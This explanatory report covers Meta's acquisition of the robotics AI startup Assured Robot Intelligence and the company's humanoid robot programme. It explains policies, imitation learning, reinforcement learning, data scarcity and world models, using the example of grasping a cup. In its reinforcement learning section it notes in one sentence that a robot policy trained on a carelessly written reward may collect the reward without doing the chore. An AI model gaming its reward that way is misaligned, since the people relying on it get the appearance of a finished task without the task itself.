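# The Assured Robot Intelligence team's role in Meta's humanoid robot programme

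## Background: the teams, the people and the robotics terms

Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI) was a startup of about 20 people building AI models for humanoid robots. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, completed its purchase of ARI on 1 May 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026). Meta put the team in its AI research division and asked it to work with the company's humanoid robot group on control and learning. Meta has since built a prototype humanoid and begun a second as part of a push into home robots, according to people who spoke to The Information for *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*. The team's role matters because these robots need software that decides how they move.

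### The teams and the people

ARI joined Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), a division formed in mid-2025 that also builds Meta's language models. Alexandr Wang heads MSL. According to Meta's profile *Alexandr Wang*, he founded Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at MIT. He joined Meta as its first chief AI officer in June 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI.

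Meta set up Meta Robotics Studio in 2025 to develop the underlying technology for humanoid robots. Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026) and Bloomberg both describe ARI's people as joining MSL and working with the Studio from there. SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026) places the Studio inside MSL, though other reports of the deal do not say so. If SiliconANGLE is right, the robot builders and the ARI team are under the same chief.

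ARI was about a year old when Meta bought it, with staff in San Diego and New York. It had 20 employees, according to a post by co-founder Xiaolong Wang on the day of the sale, which Business Insider reported in *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to advance humanoid robotics efforts*. The startup wanted humanoids to do all kinds of physical labour, including household chores, TechCrunch reported in *Meta buys robotics startup to bolster its humanoid AI ambitions*. ARI's website was a single page with no information about its software, so the best guide to its methods is the research its founders published as academics.

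Reports of the sale name two co-founders. Lerrel Pinto is an assistant professor of computer science at New York University who works on robot learning. He earlier co-founded Fauna Robotics, a humanoid startup. He left it in 2025, and Amazon bought it in March 2026. Xiaolong Wang is an associate professor at the University of California San Diego and a former Nvidia researcher. On X, he now gives his title as research director at MSL. He did some of his work on humanoids with Xuxin Cheng, one of his doctoral students in San Diego. In 2024 the two published papers on expressive whole-body movement in humanoids and on controlling a robot through a virtual-reality headset.

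### How a learned controller picks up a cup

The founders work in physical AI, which is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. For example, a humanoid might pick a cup off a low shelf when someone tells it to.

A camera in the robot's head supplies an image, and a sensor in each joint reports that joint's angle. These readings and the instruction, such as "pick up the cup", go into the policy, the learned function that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* gives the usual notation, π(s) → a, in which the policy π maps a state s to an action a. Each action is one small movement, expressed as a list of numbers, such as target angles for the elbow and each finger joint. The motors push the joints towards those targets, and the hand moves a few centimetres. The camera and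 joint sensors then send new readings to the policy, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the hand.

The s in that formula stands for the full state of the world, which the robot never has. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI*, an image can show an object's shape while its weight and friction stay uncertain. The robot may close its fingers without grasping the cup, and it can find this out only from later readings, so the loop matters more than any single well-chosen movement.

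Most current policies output a short sequence of movements at once, which researchers call an action chunk. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), for example, the policy for a chess-playing robot arm takes in two camera views, the positions of six joints, an instruction and the current stage of the task. It outputs 50 joint targets at 15 per second, or just over three seconds of movement. The arm carries out the first 10, which takes about two thirds of a second, and then the policy generates a new chunk from updated observations.

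Humanoids use the same scheme at different speeds. In *Language-Forcing* (2026), the robot receives 50 commands a second and a new plan every 0.4 seconds, and the policy takes 91 milliseconds to compute each plan on one graphics card. The humanoid in *Z-sight* (2026) carries out a whole chunk of 30 steps, at 10 steps a second, before starting the next. Three seconds can therefore pass between plans, and if a child moves the cup in that time, the hand will miss it.

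A humanoid also has to stay upright while it does all this, and developers often give that job to a second, faster controller. The *Z-sight* robot has one that corrects its balance 50 times a second. *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a Google model called Gemini Robotics On-Device to a humanoid, splits the work at the waist. The policy sets joint angles for the arms and hands, but for the lower body it sets only a speed across the floor and an angle to turn to. A separate learned controller converts both into commands for every joint. The policy cannot command a crouch, which a robot needs in order to pick up a cup from a low shelf. The knees bend and the torso leans while the arm reaches, and each of these movements shifts the robot's weight. Whole-body control means moving the legs, torso, arms and hands together so that a robot can work without falling, and it was part of the job Meta gave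 ARI.

A policy that could only fetch one cup with one robot would hardly justify the effort of developing it, so researchers are interested in robot foundation models, which are large models trained on varied data and meant to serve many tasks and robots. Google DeepMind is trying to build one that can move between robot bodies, as Rogers reports in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*. The chess arm is a small-scale example. Its policy began as π0.5, a ready-made model with 4.1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that had never been trained on that make of arm. The researchers then retrained 2.7 billion of the parameters for their own task.

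Much of what such a model transfers between tasks is knowledge of what things look like. Gao and colleagues describe a test in which the developers of π0.5 removed web images and text from its training data. The robot did about as well as before on familiar household tasks but worse with unfamiliar kinds of objects. Web data can help a robot recognise an oddly shaped cup, but it contains nothing about how hard to squeeze it. General-purpose models have begun to learn some physical skills too. According to Vedder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learned partly from first-person human video and recordings of people operating robots, and it can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

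### How the policy learns

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. The demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. For *Z-sight*, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset moved their own arms and the robot copied the movements, while a computer recorded the camera frames, joint readings and commands ten times a second. A ten-second reach for a cup would produce about a hundred examples, each pairing the camera and joint data with the operator's commands.

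Training then works by guess and correction, as Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). The model receives the sensed half of an example and predicts the action. A program compares the prediction with what the operator did and nudges the parameters to shrink the difference. The simplest form of this, behaviour cloning, amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

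where θ stands for the parameters, h for what the robot has sensed so far, g for the task and a for the operator's action. The quantity falls as the policy gives more probability to the operator's choices, averaged over all the recordings.

A well-known weakness of the method is that the recordings cover the situations a competent operator got into, and the policy, being less competent, soon gets into others. If the wrist is slightly off, the view of the cup matches no demonstration, the next movement is worse, and the errors accumulate. Gao and colleagues also mention that if some operators take cups by the handle and others by the rim, a policy that averages the two will grab somewhere in between and miss both. Newer training methods are better at keeping the alternatives separate, but they do less about the first problem, because the recordings still lack the situations the policy gets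 into.

Reinforcement learning drops the demonstration and scores the outcome. The policy learns by trial and error against a numerical reward, say 1 when the cup leaves the shelf in the robot's hand and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the parameters that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.99, lifting the cup is worth about 0.37 at step 100 and about 0.13 at step 200, which favours policies that lift it sooner. Nobody needs to show the policy how to lift the cup, and it may find a grip no operator would have tried. If the reward was carelessly written, the policy may also find a way to collect it without doing the chore.

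Learning by trial and error can take many attempts. In QT-Opt, an experiment that Gao and colleagues summarise, seven robot arms made over 580,000 attempts to grasp objects from a bin, which took roughly 800 robot-hours. This was possible because a program could judge success by comparing pictures of the bin before and after each attempt, and dropping the object back in set up the next one. Practising with a cup on a shelf is harder to repeat, because something has to put the cup back each time and clear up the pieces if the robot knocks it off and breaks it.

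Simulation training avoids this by moving the practice into software that calculates how bodies move and collide. Thousands of simulated robots can practise reaching for cups at the same time without breaking any real ones. But skills learned in simulation can fail on a real robot. If the software has the friction slightly wrong, a grip that holds in simulation can slip in the kitchen. In one comparison in the survey by Gao and colleagues, a policy for opening cabinets that was trained in an exact digital copy of the scene succeeded every time in simulation but only 25% of the time on the real cabinet. Varying the simulated conditions more widely during training raised the real-world success rate to 55%. Training on an assortment of similar cabinets, without an exact copy, raised it to 90%.

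Developers can combine these methods, for example by training a policy by imitation and then improving it with rewards in simulation. The balance controller under an imitation-trained policy is also often trained with reinforcement learning, as in *CLIFT*.

### Why robots are short of training data

Developers could train language models on books, web pages and code that people had already written for other purposes. Any passage serves as a training example as it stands, because the model can guess each next word and the passage contains the right answer. Potter cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text exist.

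No such stock exists for robots. A home video of someone taking a cup from a shelf shows the hand but does not record joint angles or the force in the fingers, and the person's arm is built differently from the robot's. Somebody has to run a robot or a simulator to get the full record, with sensing, commands and physical results aligned in time. *Teach and Grow* (2026) gives this as a reason general robot learning stays expensive. Teleoperation needs a robot and a person for every hour of recording. The operator usually cannot feel what the robot touches, which makes delicate handling clumsy. Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

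*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, the best-known pooled collection of robot recordings, is about 1/200,000 the size of the text in a large language model's training set. That estimate dates from mid-2025 and excludes companies' private data. More recent collections are larger but still modest. The training data for *UniWAM* (2026) total about 10,000 hours, half of which are recordings of human hands.

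*Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) notes that no single format can hold the movements of differently built robots without losing some of their physical meaning, which limits the benefit of pooling recordings. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which policies coped better with new situations as the training data covered more places and objects, while further demonstrations in the same setting helped less and less. Caixin, a Chinese business outlet, reported on 24 November 2026 in *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* that the data behind many robot models lack variety in the settings they cover.

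Researchers disagree about whether a lack of data is the field's only problem. Vedder calls robotics "science rich and data poor", which suggests that the methods are known and only the data is missing. Matthew Johnson-Roberson, a dean at Vanderbilt University, thinks the methods are incomplete too. In Vanderbilt University's *Dean Matthew Johnson-Roberson on the Automated Podcast* (2026), he argues that robotics has no equivalent of the simple learning objective that let language models grow so fast. The cup example gives his view some support. The next word in an existing text is known, but the operator's grip was only one of several that would have worked, and a robot could match it closely and still fail to lift the cup.

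Less than three months before Meta bought his company, Pinto gave a talk at Rutgers University, which the Bloustein School summarised in *Guest Speaker Lerrel Pinto* (2026). He argued that robot data is expensive, slow to collect and narrow, and that nobody knows which demonstrations matter, so collecting more of the same is a dead end. On that view, even Meta could not close the gap by buying more robots and hiring more operators.

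## February 2025 to April 2026: Meta's humanoid programme before the acquisition

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had raised a similar worry about the shortage of robot data in September 2025, some months before Pinto's talk. He was talking about Tesla, but Meta's own humanoid team, set up earlier that year, faced the same problem.

### A new team in Reality Labs

Meta told its employees on 14 February 2025 that it was forming a humanoid robot team, according to Bloomberg's *Meta plans major investment into AI-powered humanoid robots* (2025). The team was part of Reality Labs, the hardware division that makes Meta's Quest headsets and smart glasses. Marc Whitten led it, reported to Bosworth and could hire about 100 engineers in the first year. He had resigned that month as chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. Before Cruise, he had worked in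 consumer electronics, as a founding engineer of Microsoft's Xbox and as head of Amazon's entertainment devices division, according to GeekWire.

Meta wanted to start with household chores. In a memo to staff, Bosworth wrote of "consumer humanoid robots with a goal of maximizing Llama's platform capabilities", according to Reuters' *Meta plans investments into AI-driven humanoid robots, memo shows* (2025). The robots were thus partly a new use for Llama, then Meta's main family of AI models.

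Bosworth also argued that Reality Labs had already developed much of what a robot needs, including hand tracking and always-on sensors. A headset has to locate the wearer's fingers using cameras on a moving head, and a humanoid reaching for a cup has much the same problem. Executives told colleagues that data from headsets and glasses could help too, but they still expected humanoids to be harder than self-driving cars, because streets are fairly standardised and every home has a different layout. One person on the project told Bloomberg that it could take years before other companies' products could run on Meta's technology.

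The early plans included tools to handle safety problems, such as a person's hand getting caught in a robot's moving parts or a battery running out during a task. A dead battery is a worse problem for a humanoid than for most machines, because its motors must work constantly to keep it standing. If it loses power, it may fall on whatever is next to it.

### Meta Robotics Studio and its first hires

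By September 2025 reporters were using the name Meta Robotics Studio. *Meta poaches Apple researcher as hiring shifts from skills to ideas* (Jones, 2025) described the Studio as a Reality Labs department created in February, so the name appears to refer to Whitten's team.

The Studio's early staff included robot specialists and veterans of Meta's glasses projects. Sangbae Kim came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his MIT lab's website lists three former members as working at Meta. Jinsong Yu, who had designed the software for Meta's Orion glasses prototype, put off retirement to join. Ning Li, a 15-year Meta employee, led the engineering. In September, Jian Zhang, Apple's lead AI researcher for robotics, moved to the Studio. Meta confirmed the move, according to a report carried by The Japan Times.

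That autumn the team also got its first product manager, Li-Chen Miller, who had run Meta's smart glasses division. Chang and Hsiao's *Meta Platforms accelerates robotics efforts with leadership changes and expanded hiring* reported nearly 40 vacancies in November, including one for a director of operations for robot products. Meta was evidently considering a commercial product, even if it was years away.

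These hires also help show where the Studio sits within Meta. heise online's *This time also a robot expert* reported that Zhang had gone to the Studio, whereas other researchers leaving Apple for Meta had gone to MSL. In November Chang and Hsiao still placed the robotics team in Reality Labs. If SiliconANGLE is right that MSL includes the Studio, Meta must have moved it in the six months before it bought ARI. That is possible, but "work closely" in Bloomberg's report of the deal suggests that the Studio was a separate group.

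Some of Meta's robotics expertise was outside the Studio. Ashish Kumar, who had led AI for Tesla's Optimus humanoid, joined Meta in September 2025 as a researcher on its AI team, according to Electrek (2025).

### Why Bosworth thought hands were the hard part

Bosworth explained the programme's strategy to the journalist Alex Heath the same month. In *Humanoid robots are Meta's next 'AR-size bet'*, Heath (2025) took "AR-size bet" to mean that Meta planned to spend billions of dollars, as it had on augmented reality (AR), which overlays digital images on the wearer's view. Bosworth said he had started the work at the direction of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He thought hardware was difficult but software was the bottleneck, above all the software for dexterous manipulation, or skilled use of the hands.

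He picked up Heath's glass of water to make the point. He said that robots can stand, run and do flips "because the ground is a super stable thing", but that a robot reaching for the glass would probably crush it or spill the water.

Walking is easier for a robot because the floor stays still and pushes back predictably. The robot's designers know the length and weight of its legs, and its sensors measure how far it is tilting. If a foot lands a centimetre out of place, the next step can usually correct for it. A hard, flat floor is also easy to simulate, so engineers can train a walking policy in software and transfer much of the skill to a real robot. Stairs and loose rugs make walking harder, but the robot's body stays the same and there are still only a few points of contact.

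With a glass, the robot has to find the right force for an object it may never have touched before. When two fingertips hold a glass from opposite sides, friction has to support its weight, which requires each finger to press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where m is the mass of the glass and its contents, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how well the fingertips grip the surface. For a glass weighing 300 grams with its water, and a μ of 0.5, each finger must press with about 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ drops to 0.2, the force rises to more than 7 newtons. A camera may not show the difference. Always squeezing hard is no solution, since a grip that holds a wet glass could crush a paper cup.

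Bosworth's other example was fetching a set of keys from a jeans pocket. The robot's cameras can't help once the hand is inside, and every contact changes what the next movement should be. The fingers have to tell a key from a coin or a seam by touch while the cloth bunches up around them and the keys turn on their ring. The hand then has to close on the keys without gripping the lining, and come out without snagging.

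Bosworth told Heath that the "sensor loop doesn't exist" for a humanoid to do this. This loop is the cycle of sensing and moving from the cup example, with touch as the input. It has to be fast because an object that slips out of a hand falls about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second and nearly 80 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, the time between plans for the robot in *Language-Forcing*. A policy that could detect the slip only at its next plan would do so at about the time the glass hit the floor.

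Touch sensors for robot hands exist, so Bosworth presumably meant that nobody had joined them to a controller that could use them this well. His next remark, "So you have to build that data set," supports that reading. Two undated Meta job advertisements are also consistent with his view. One, reposted by The Rundown AI as *AI Research Scientist, Robotics*, was for someone to plan the collection of touch data at scale and train robot foundation models to use it. The other was for a scientist at the Studio itself to develop new contact sensors and the feedback controllers around them.

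### The world model

Bosworth said the robotics group was working with MSL on a "world model" that could "do the software simulation required to animate a dexterous hand". A world model is a learned simulator of what happens next. Given an action, it predicts the result:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here ŝ is the state the model predicts one step after the robot takes action a in state s. With a good enough model, a robot could compare several ways of curling its fingers around the keys and choose the one with the best predicted result. Engineers could also train a policy inside the model, as they would in an ordinary simulator. Bosworth's wording does not make clear which of these uses Meta intended.

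A learned simulator can pick up the stiffness of denim or the friction of a key against a coin from recordings of hands at work, so nobody has to write these properties down. But the recordings must include touch, and Bosworth had just described a shortage of such data. Small errors also build up because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If a model had an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, it would get 50 steps in a row right only about 60% of the time.

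Bosworth told Heath that the effort depended on MSL, Alexandr Wang's new division: "We wouldn't be doing this if we didn't have the lab." But Meta had formed the robotics team in February 2025, months before it created MSL in the middle of the year. The original plan was to build on Llama. By September Bosworth was counting on models that MSL had yet to produce.

### The contrast with Tesla

Heath asked Bosworth about Elon Musk's approach to Optimus. Bosworth replied that Tesla had built its self-driving system on the belief that cameras and enough data should be sufficient, without the laser sensors some rivals use, because people drive by sight. He could see how Tesla's cars supplied that data, but said, "I can't figure out how they're going to get robotic data."

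People already drive the cars, so every trip can pair what the cameras saw with what the driver did, much like a teleoperation recording, and owners produce this data through ordinary use. There is no comparable fleet of humanoids that customers control through household chores. Cameras also replace a driver's senses better than a hand's, since most of what matters on a road is visible from the car.

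Kumar gave a different account when he left Tesla for Meta that month. In a post quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Optimus AI Lead Departs for Meta* (2025), he wrote that his team had replaced the classical control software with reinforcement learning and was "scaling dexterity by learning from videos". If that works, Tesla does have a plentiful source of robot data. But Kumar gave no results in the post, and video does not record force. Bosworth may have dismissed the approach too quickly, but his example of the keys is a hard case for it.

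The two companies also differed over hands. "I don't think you need 23 degrees of freedom in your hand," Bosworth said, adding that he would like two thumbs. A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move, such as a finger bending or swinging sideways. The policy has to output a correct value for each one at every step, so simpler hands would make his software problem smaller, but they would lack some of the grips a human hand can manage.

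### The plan to supply other robot makers

Meta was building its own humanoid, which staff called "Metabot", but Bosworth told Heath he did not care about being the manufacturer and wanted to license the software to any company "as long as your robot meets these specs". Meta had had this idea since the start of the programme. In February 2025 people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that Meta's larger ambition was to make the AI, sensors and software for robots that a range of companies would build and sell. Meta had begun talks with the robot makers Unitree and Figure AI. It would use its own hardware for testing, though it might later sell a Meta-branded robot.

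Bloomberg compared the plan to Google supplying the Android operating system to many phone makers and Qualcomm selling them chips. By September, the software part of Meta's plan was fairly definite, but the chip part was still vague. Bosworth said Nvidia and Qualcomm were competing to provide the chips for humanoids and that Meta was "considering all those pieces", which could mean making its own computing hardware or choosing whose to use.

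Android works because phones are alike in the ways that matter to an app. A tap in the corner means the same thing on a large screen as on a small one. But robot bodies differ in ways that matter a great deal to a policy. If an arm's upper arm and forearm are each 30 centimetres long, pointing the upper arm forward and bending the elbow upwards at a right angle puts the hand 30 centimetres in front of the shoulder and 30 above it. On an arm with 25-centimetre segments, the same joint angles put the hand about 7 centimetres away from that spot, enough to miss a cup. The shorter arm also weighs less, so it shifts the robot's balance by a different amount.

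Developers have several ways around this. The shared model can output a hand position or walking speed, which each robot's own controller converts into joint movements. *CLIFT* does this for the lower body, which is why its policy cannot make the robot crouch. A company can instead retrain the shared model for each new robot, as the researchers did with the chess-playing arm, but this requires new recordings every time. Or it can train one model on many bodies and include a description of the current body in the input, hoping the model will also work on bodies that were not in its training data.

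Bosworth's "specs" would make any of these easier by narrowing the range of robots. They might cover where the cameras go, how quickly the joints respond and what the fingertip sensors can detect. If Meta's model learns to find keys using a particular fingertip sensor, a robot without that sensor cannot use the skill, so Meta has a reason to supply sensors along with the software. A large number of licensed robots could also produce the kind of data Tesla gets from its cars, but neither Bloomberg nor Heath mentions any plan for manufacturers or owners to send recordings back.

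### Money and missing skills in April 2026

By the spring of 2026 Meta was spending so much on AI that its spending on robotics is hard to identify. In its first-quarter results, published on 29 April, Meta (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion for the year, up from an earlier forecast of $115 billion to $135 billion. It attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data centre costs. Meta gave no figure for robots, and the $4.03 billion operating loss it reported for Reality Labs that quarter also covers headsets and glasses. In January Meta had begun cutting more than 1,000 of Reality Labs' roughly 15,000 jobs to move resources towards AI wearables and phone features, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026).

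Meta was therefore unlikely to have looked outside for help because it lacked money. The Studio had engineers for the body and the sensors, and MSL had released its first language model, Muse Spark, that April. Connecting the two meant turning a large model's grasp of a scene into movements of a particular body. Meta advertised for a Studio scientist who would write planning and control algorithms while "frequently interacting" with a separate AI team, which handled large models that interpret images and language, including some that output robot actions. This division makes sense for a company building a robot with teams of specialists, but a learned whole-body controller needs people who understand both control and large models.

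Meta already had some robotics expertise. Its Fundamental AI Research group had been publishing robotics papers since before the Studio existed, and another undated advertisement, *AI Research Scientist, Robotics (Reality Labs Research)*, shows that the company was recruiting for robot foundation models and dexterous manipulation. An outside team could add people who had already worked together on robot learning, while Meta was still hiring for those skills one by one. MSL was still advertising for specialists in reinforcement learning, world models and dexterous manipulation on 17 May 2026, just over two weeks after the ARI deal closed (Meta, *AI Research Scientist, Robotics*, 2026).

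## May 2026: the job Meta gave the ARI team

When Meta bought ARI, the robot-learning company was only a year old and had published almost nothing about what it was building.

### ARI's year as a company

Pinto and Xiaolong Wang founded ARI in May 2025, with Pinto as chief executive. The venture capital firm AIX Ventures was the first institutional investor to commit money, according to Humanoid Guide's *Meta humanoid robotics push deepens with ARI AI startup deal*. Chowdhry's *Assured Robot Intelligence Joins Meta To Help Build The Future* reports that AIX led a group of backers, and Tech Observer's *Meta acquires humanoid robotics startup ARI* calls AIX's investment seed (early-stage) funding, but neither article gives an amount.

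People close to ARI described its purpose in different ways. Xiaolong Wang wrote that the mission was to "achieve physical AGI", in an announcement quoted in Waters (2026), *Meta Expands into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do more or less any intellectual job a person can. The physical version would presumably do more or less any manual one, though Wang gave no test for when a robot would have achieved this. Nick Crance, a partner at AIX, told Business Insider that ARI focused on high-precision dexterity and manipulation, which is a much narrower aim and also the problem Bosworth thought hardest. According to Humanoid Guide's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence for humanoid push*, ARI's own description mentioned robots for high-value labour markets, which sounds more like industry than housework.

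Xiaolong Wang referred to ARI's "deep customer engagements and real-world deployments", but did not name a customer or a task, or say how many robots were deployed. He wrote that this work had convinced the founders they needed to train "a truly general-purpose physical agent". Perhaps each customer wanted something different, a model trained for one site was of little use at the next, and a company of 20 people lacked the resources to collect new recordings for every job. That would explain why customer work led ARI to a more ambitious goal, even though it often leads startups to narrow theirs.

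Business Insider groups ARI with Physical Intelligence, Generalist AI and Genesis AI, startups that make software for robots but don't build the robots' bodies. Pinto's previous company, Fauna Robotics, built a humanoid called Sprout that is 42 inches (107 centimetres) tall and can walk, grip things and dance. Fauna began supplying it to research and development partners in January 2026, and Amazon completed its purchase of the company in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Acquires Fauna Robotics, Entering Consumer Humanoid Field* (2026). Associated Press' *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026) notes that this was less than two months after Sprout's launch. Amazon therefore got a working robot that outsiders were already using, while no report of the ARI deal mentions anything comparable.

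### The deal

Meta closed the purchase of ARI on 1 May 2026. Neither Meta nor AIX would tell Business Insider the size of the deal. All of ARI's staff moved to Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to accelerate humanoid robot push*. They arrived less than three weeks before Meta was due to start laying off about 10% of its workforce, a cut that Quartz links to the company's shift of resources towards AI.

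Xiaolong Wang explained the sale by saying that "Meta's ecosystem brings together the key components" for a general-purpose humanoid, but he did not list them. Chowdhry takes him to mean infrastructure that an independent startup could not assemble, which probably includes computing power. Meta also had a robot body in development, large models to build on, and headsets and glasses with cameras. Xiaolong Wang wrote that the team would help bring "personal superintelligence into the physical world", borrowing Zuckerberg's phrase for Meta's AI ambitions. Alexandr Wang reposted the news and welcomed the team to MSL.

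### What Meta said the team would do

Meta's public account of the job is two sentences long. The first describes the company it had bought as working on "robotic intelligence designed to enable robots to understand, predict, and adapt to human behaviors". The word "designed" indicates what ARI was trying to do, and Meta did not claim that ARI's robots could already do it.

Suppose a person reaches for the same shelf as the robot. To understand her behaviour, the robot has to work out from its camera images that she is reaching for a cup and not, say, stretching. To predict it, the robot has to estimate where her arm will be a moment later. One way to write this is

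$$p\left(h_{t+k} \mid o_{1:t},\, a_{t:t+k-1}\right)$$

where h is the person's position k steps from now, o is everything the robot has observed so far and a is the series of movements it plans to make. The world model Bosworth described was for predicting the results of the robot's own actions. Here the robot also has to allow for someone who moves for her own reasons. Its planned movements still belong in the formula, because she may step back if she sees an arm swinging towards her. The output is a probability because she could go either way.

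Prediction would be useful because people move between a robot's plans. The robot in *Language-Forcing* plans every 0.4 seconds, in which time a person walking at 1.2 metres a second covers about half a metre. The *Z-sight* humanoid can go three seconds between plans, long enough for the same person to walk 3.6 metres. A robot that plans around a person's current position could reach into the spot they are about to occupy. Meta did not say whether ARI had a separate predictor for this or hoped a policy trained on enough examples would learn to leave room for people by itself.

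"Adapt" could refer to two different abilities. A robot might pause its arm because a child has run past, which requires fast sensing and a policy that can change its plan. A robot that can do this might still be unable to learn over several weeks that a household keeps its cups upside down. That learning requires a memory or some way to update the robot's parameters after delivery.

Meta's sentence is, oddly, about people, while ARI's investor talked about hands and objects. The more natural reading is that Meta was describing robots working around people. Another possible explanation is that a model that can interpret what people are doing also helps robots learn from human experience, which the founders wanted. Recognizing in a video that a hand is turning a lid, for example, is part of teaching a robot to turn one.

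Meta said these robots would operate in "complex and dynamic environments" but did not give examples. eWeek's *Meta Buys Robotics Startup ARI in Push Toward 'Physical AGI'* (2026) offers its own examples, kitchens and warehouses. The two places call for different robots. A warehouse operator can keep people out of a robot's path, train those who work near it and hire a technician. A family can do none of this in its kitchen, so a home robot depends much more on the abilities in Meta's first sentence.

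In its second sentence, Meta said ARI would contribute its knowledge of "designing models and frontier capabilities" in robot control and self-learning, including whole-body control of humanoids, according to ICTbusiness' *Meta Acquires Startup Assured Robot Intelligence*. Meta set no date and named no task for a robot to perform, and as Waters points out, it had not announced a consumer humanoid either.

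"Designing models" is probably the most informative part. Quartz paraphrases it as model architecture, meaning what goes into a model, what comes out and how the parts in between connect. For a humanoid, this includes deciding whether one network should turn camera images directly into joint angles or a slower network should feed a faster one, and how many movements to plan at a time. These decisions come early and are hard to change, because a new architecture usually means training the model again. If the ARI team is making them for Meta's humanoid, it has more influence than its size suggests.

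Robot control is a much looser term, covering everything from choosing which cup to pick up to setting the current in an elbow motor a thousand times a second. Researchers who train large policies tend to work closer to the choice of cup, and control engineers closer to the motor current. Meta did not say how far towards motor control the ARI team's responsibility extends.

Meta did not define self-learning. SiliconANGLE explains it as teaching a neural network new tasks through trial and error, which would make it another name for reinforcement learning. Pinto's record suggests a second meaning, since he became known for having robots collect and label their own training data, as MIT Technology Review's *Lerrel Pinto* describes. In QT-Opt, a program similarly judged whether each attempt by the grasping arms had succeeded. Such data can be used for reinforcement learning or for other purposes,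 and Meta may well have meant both. Meta also did not say whether the learning would take place in simulation, on robots in a laboratory or on robots in customers' homes, though learning in homes would be by far the hardest to make safe.

Whole-body humanoid control is the most specific item, since researchers use the term for a recognised technical problem. Its inclusion shows that Meta wanted the team to work on more than arms. Reports differ on how central it is. ICTbusiness writes that ARI's expertise extends to whole-body control, which could place it at the edge of what the team knows. Quartz presents whole-body humanoids as the purpose of all the other techniques. eWeek writes that Meta hopes ARI will solve the problem of making a robot balance, walk and use its hands at once. Meta's own wording indicates that ARI will work on this problem but does not promise a solution.

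### Working with Meta Robotics Studio

Meta also said the team would work closely with the Studio, without saying who would do what. The ARI team probably designs and trains the models in MSL, while the Studio builds the body and sensors and puts everything together on a robot. No source sets out this division, which is inferred from where the two groups sit and what each is known for. Their work may also overlap. eWeek describes the Studio as working on both hardware and software, and Meta's earlier advertisement for a Studio scientist included writing planning and control algorithms. According to a summary of Bloomberg's report in Index.vn's *Meta acquires ARI to fuel humanoid robot push*, Meta planned to use ARI's technology alongside its own robot software. The Studio therefore probably had its own controllers before ARI arrived, and Meta would have had to decide which to keep.

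Whole-body control would be hard to divide between model builders and robot builders in any case. To train a balancing policy in simulation, the model builders need the robot builders to tell them how much each part weighs, how strongly each joint can push and how long each motor takes to respond. If the robot builders fit a heavier hand, reaching pulls the robot further forward, and a policy trained on the old hand may let it tip over. The model builders' choices also affect the hardware. A model with 4.1 billion parameters, the size of π0.5, takes up about 8 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and the robot needs a computer that can run it without draining the battery.

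Diagnosing faults would also involve both the model and the hardware. When a robot drops a cup, the policy may have chosen a bad grip, the fingertip sensor may have reported the contact late, or a finger joint may have been weaker than its specification. Engineers often need the model's outputs and the motor readings from the same instant to tell these causes apart, so "work closely", though vague, fairly describes what the job would require.

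The Studio was probably in Reality Labs at the time of the deal, not in MSL as SiliconANGLE reported, though Meta does not appear to have confirmed this. Business Insider, which obtained a memo about the formation of the robotics group, puts the Studio in Reality Labs and describes MSL as separate, though the two divisions have become increasingly intertwined through AI hardware and robotics. It also mentions that Meta had expanded a hardware team for MSL, which SiliconANGLE may have confused with the Studio. If the Studio was in Reality Labs, the ARI team reported up to Alexandr Wang while the people building its robot reported up to Bosworth, and a dispute over, say, how many joints the hand should have could go a long way up the company before reaching someone with the authority to settle it.

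The founders seem to have kept senior roles. Xiaolong Wang calls himself a research director at MSL. Tech Observer wrote that both founders were expected to lead robotics research in Meta's AI division, but gave no title for Pinto. Such a role is plausible for him, as he was ARI's chief executive. It is unclear how much of his time Pinto spends working for Meta, because Waters writes that he "previously taught" at New York University, whereas Business Insider calls him a professor there.

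### A research team or a remote control?

Waters thinks Meta bought ARI more for its people and their expertise than for a finished product, and most of the evidence supports this. Meta put the whole staff into a research division, said the deal would bring it expertise, and named no ARI product that it would sell or continue. It also did not say what would happen to ARI's customers, which would be strange if it had wanted the business.

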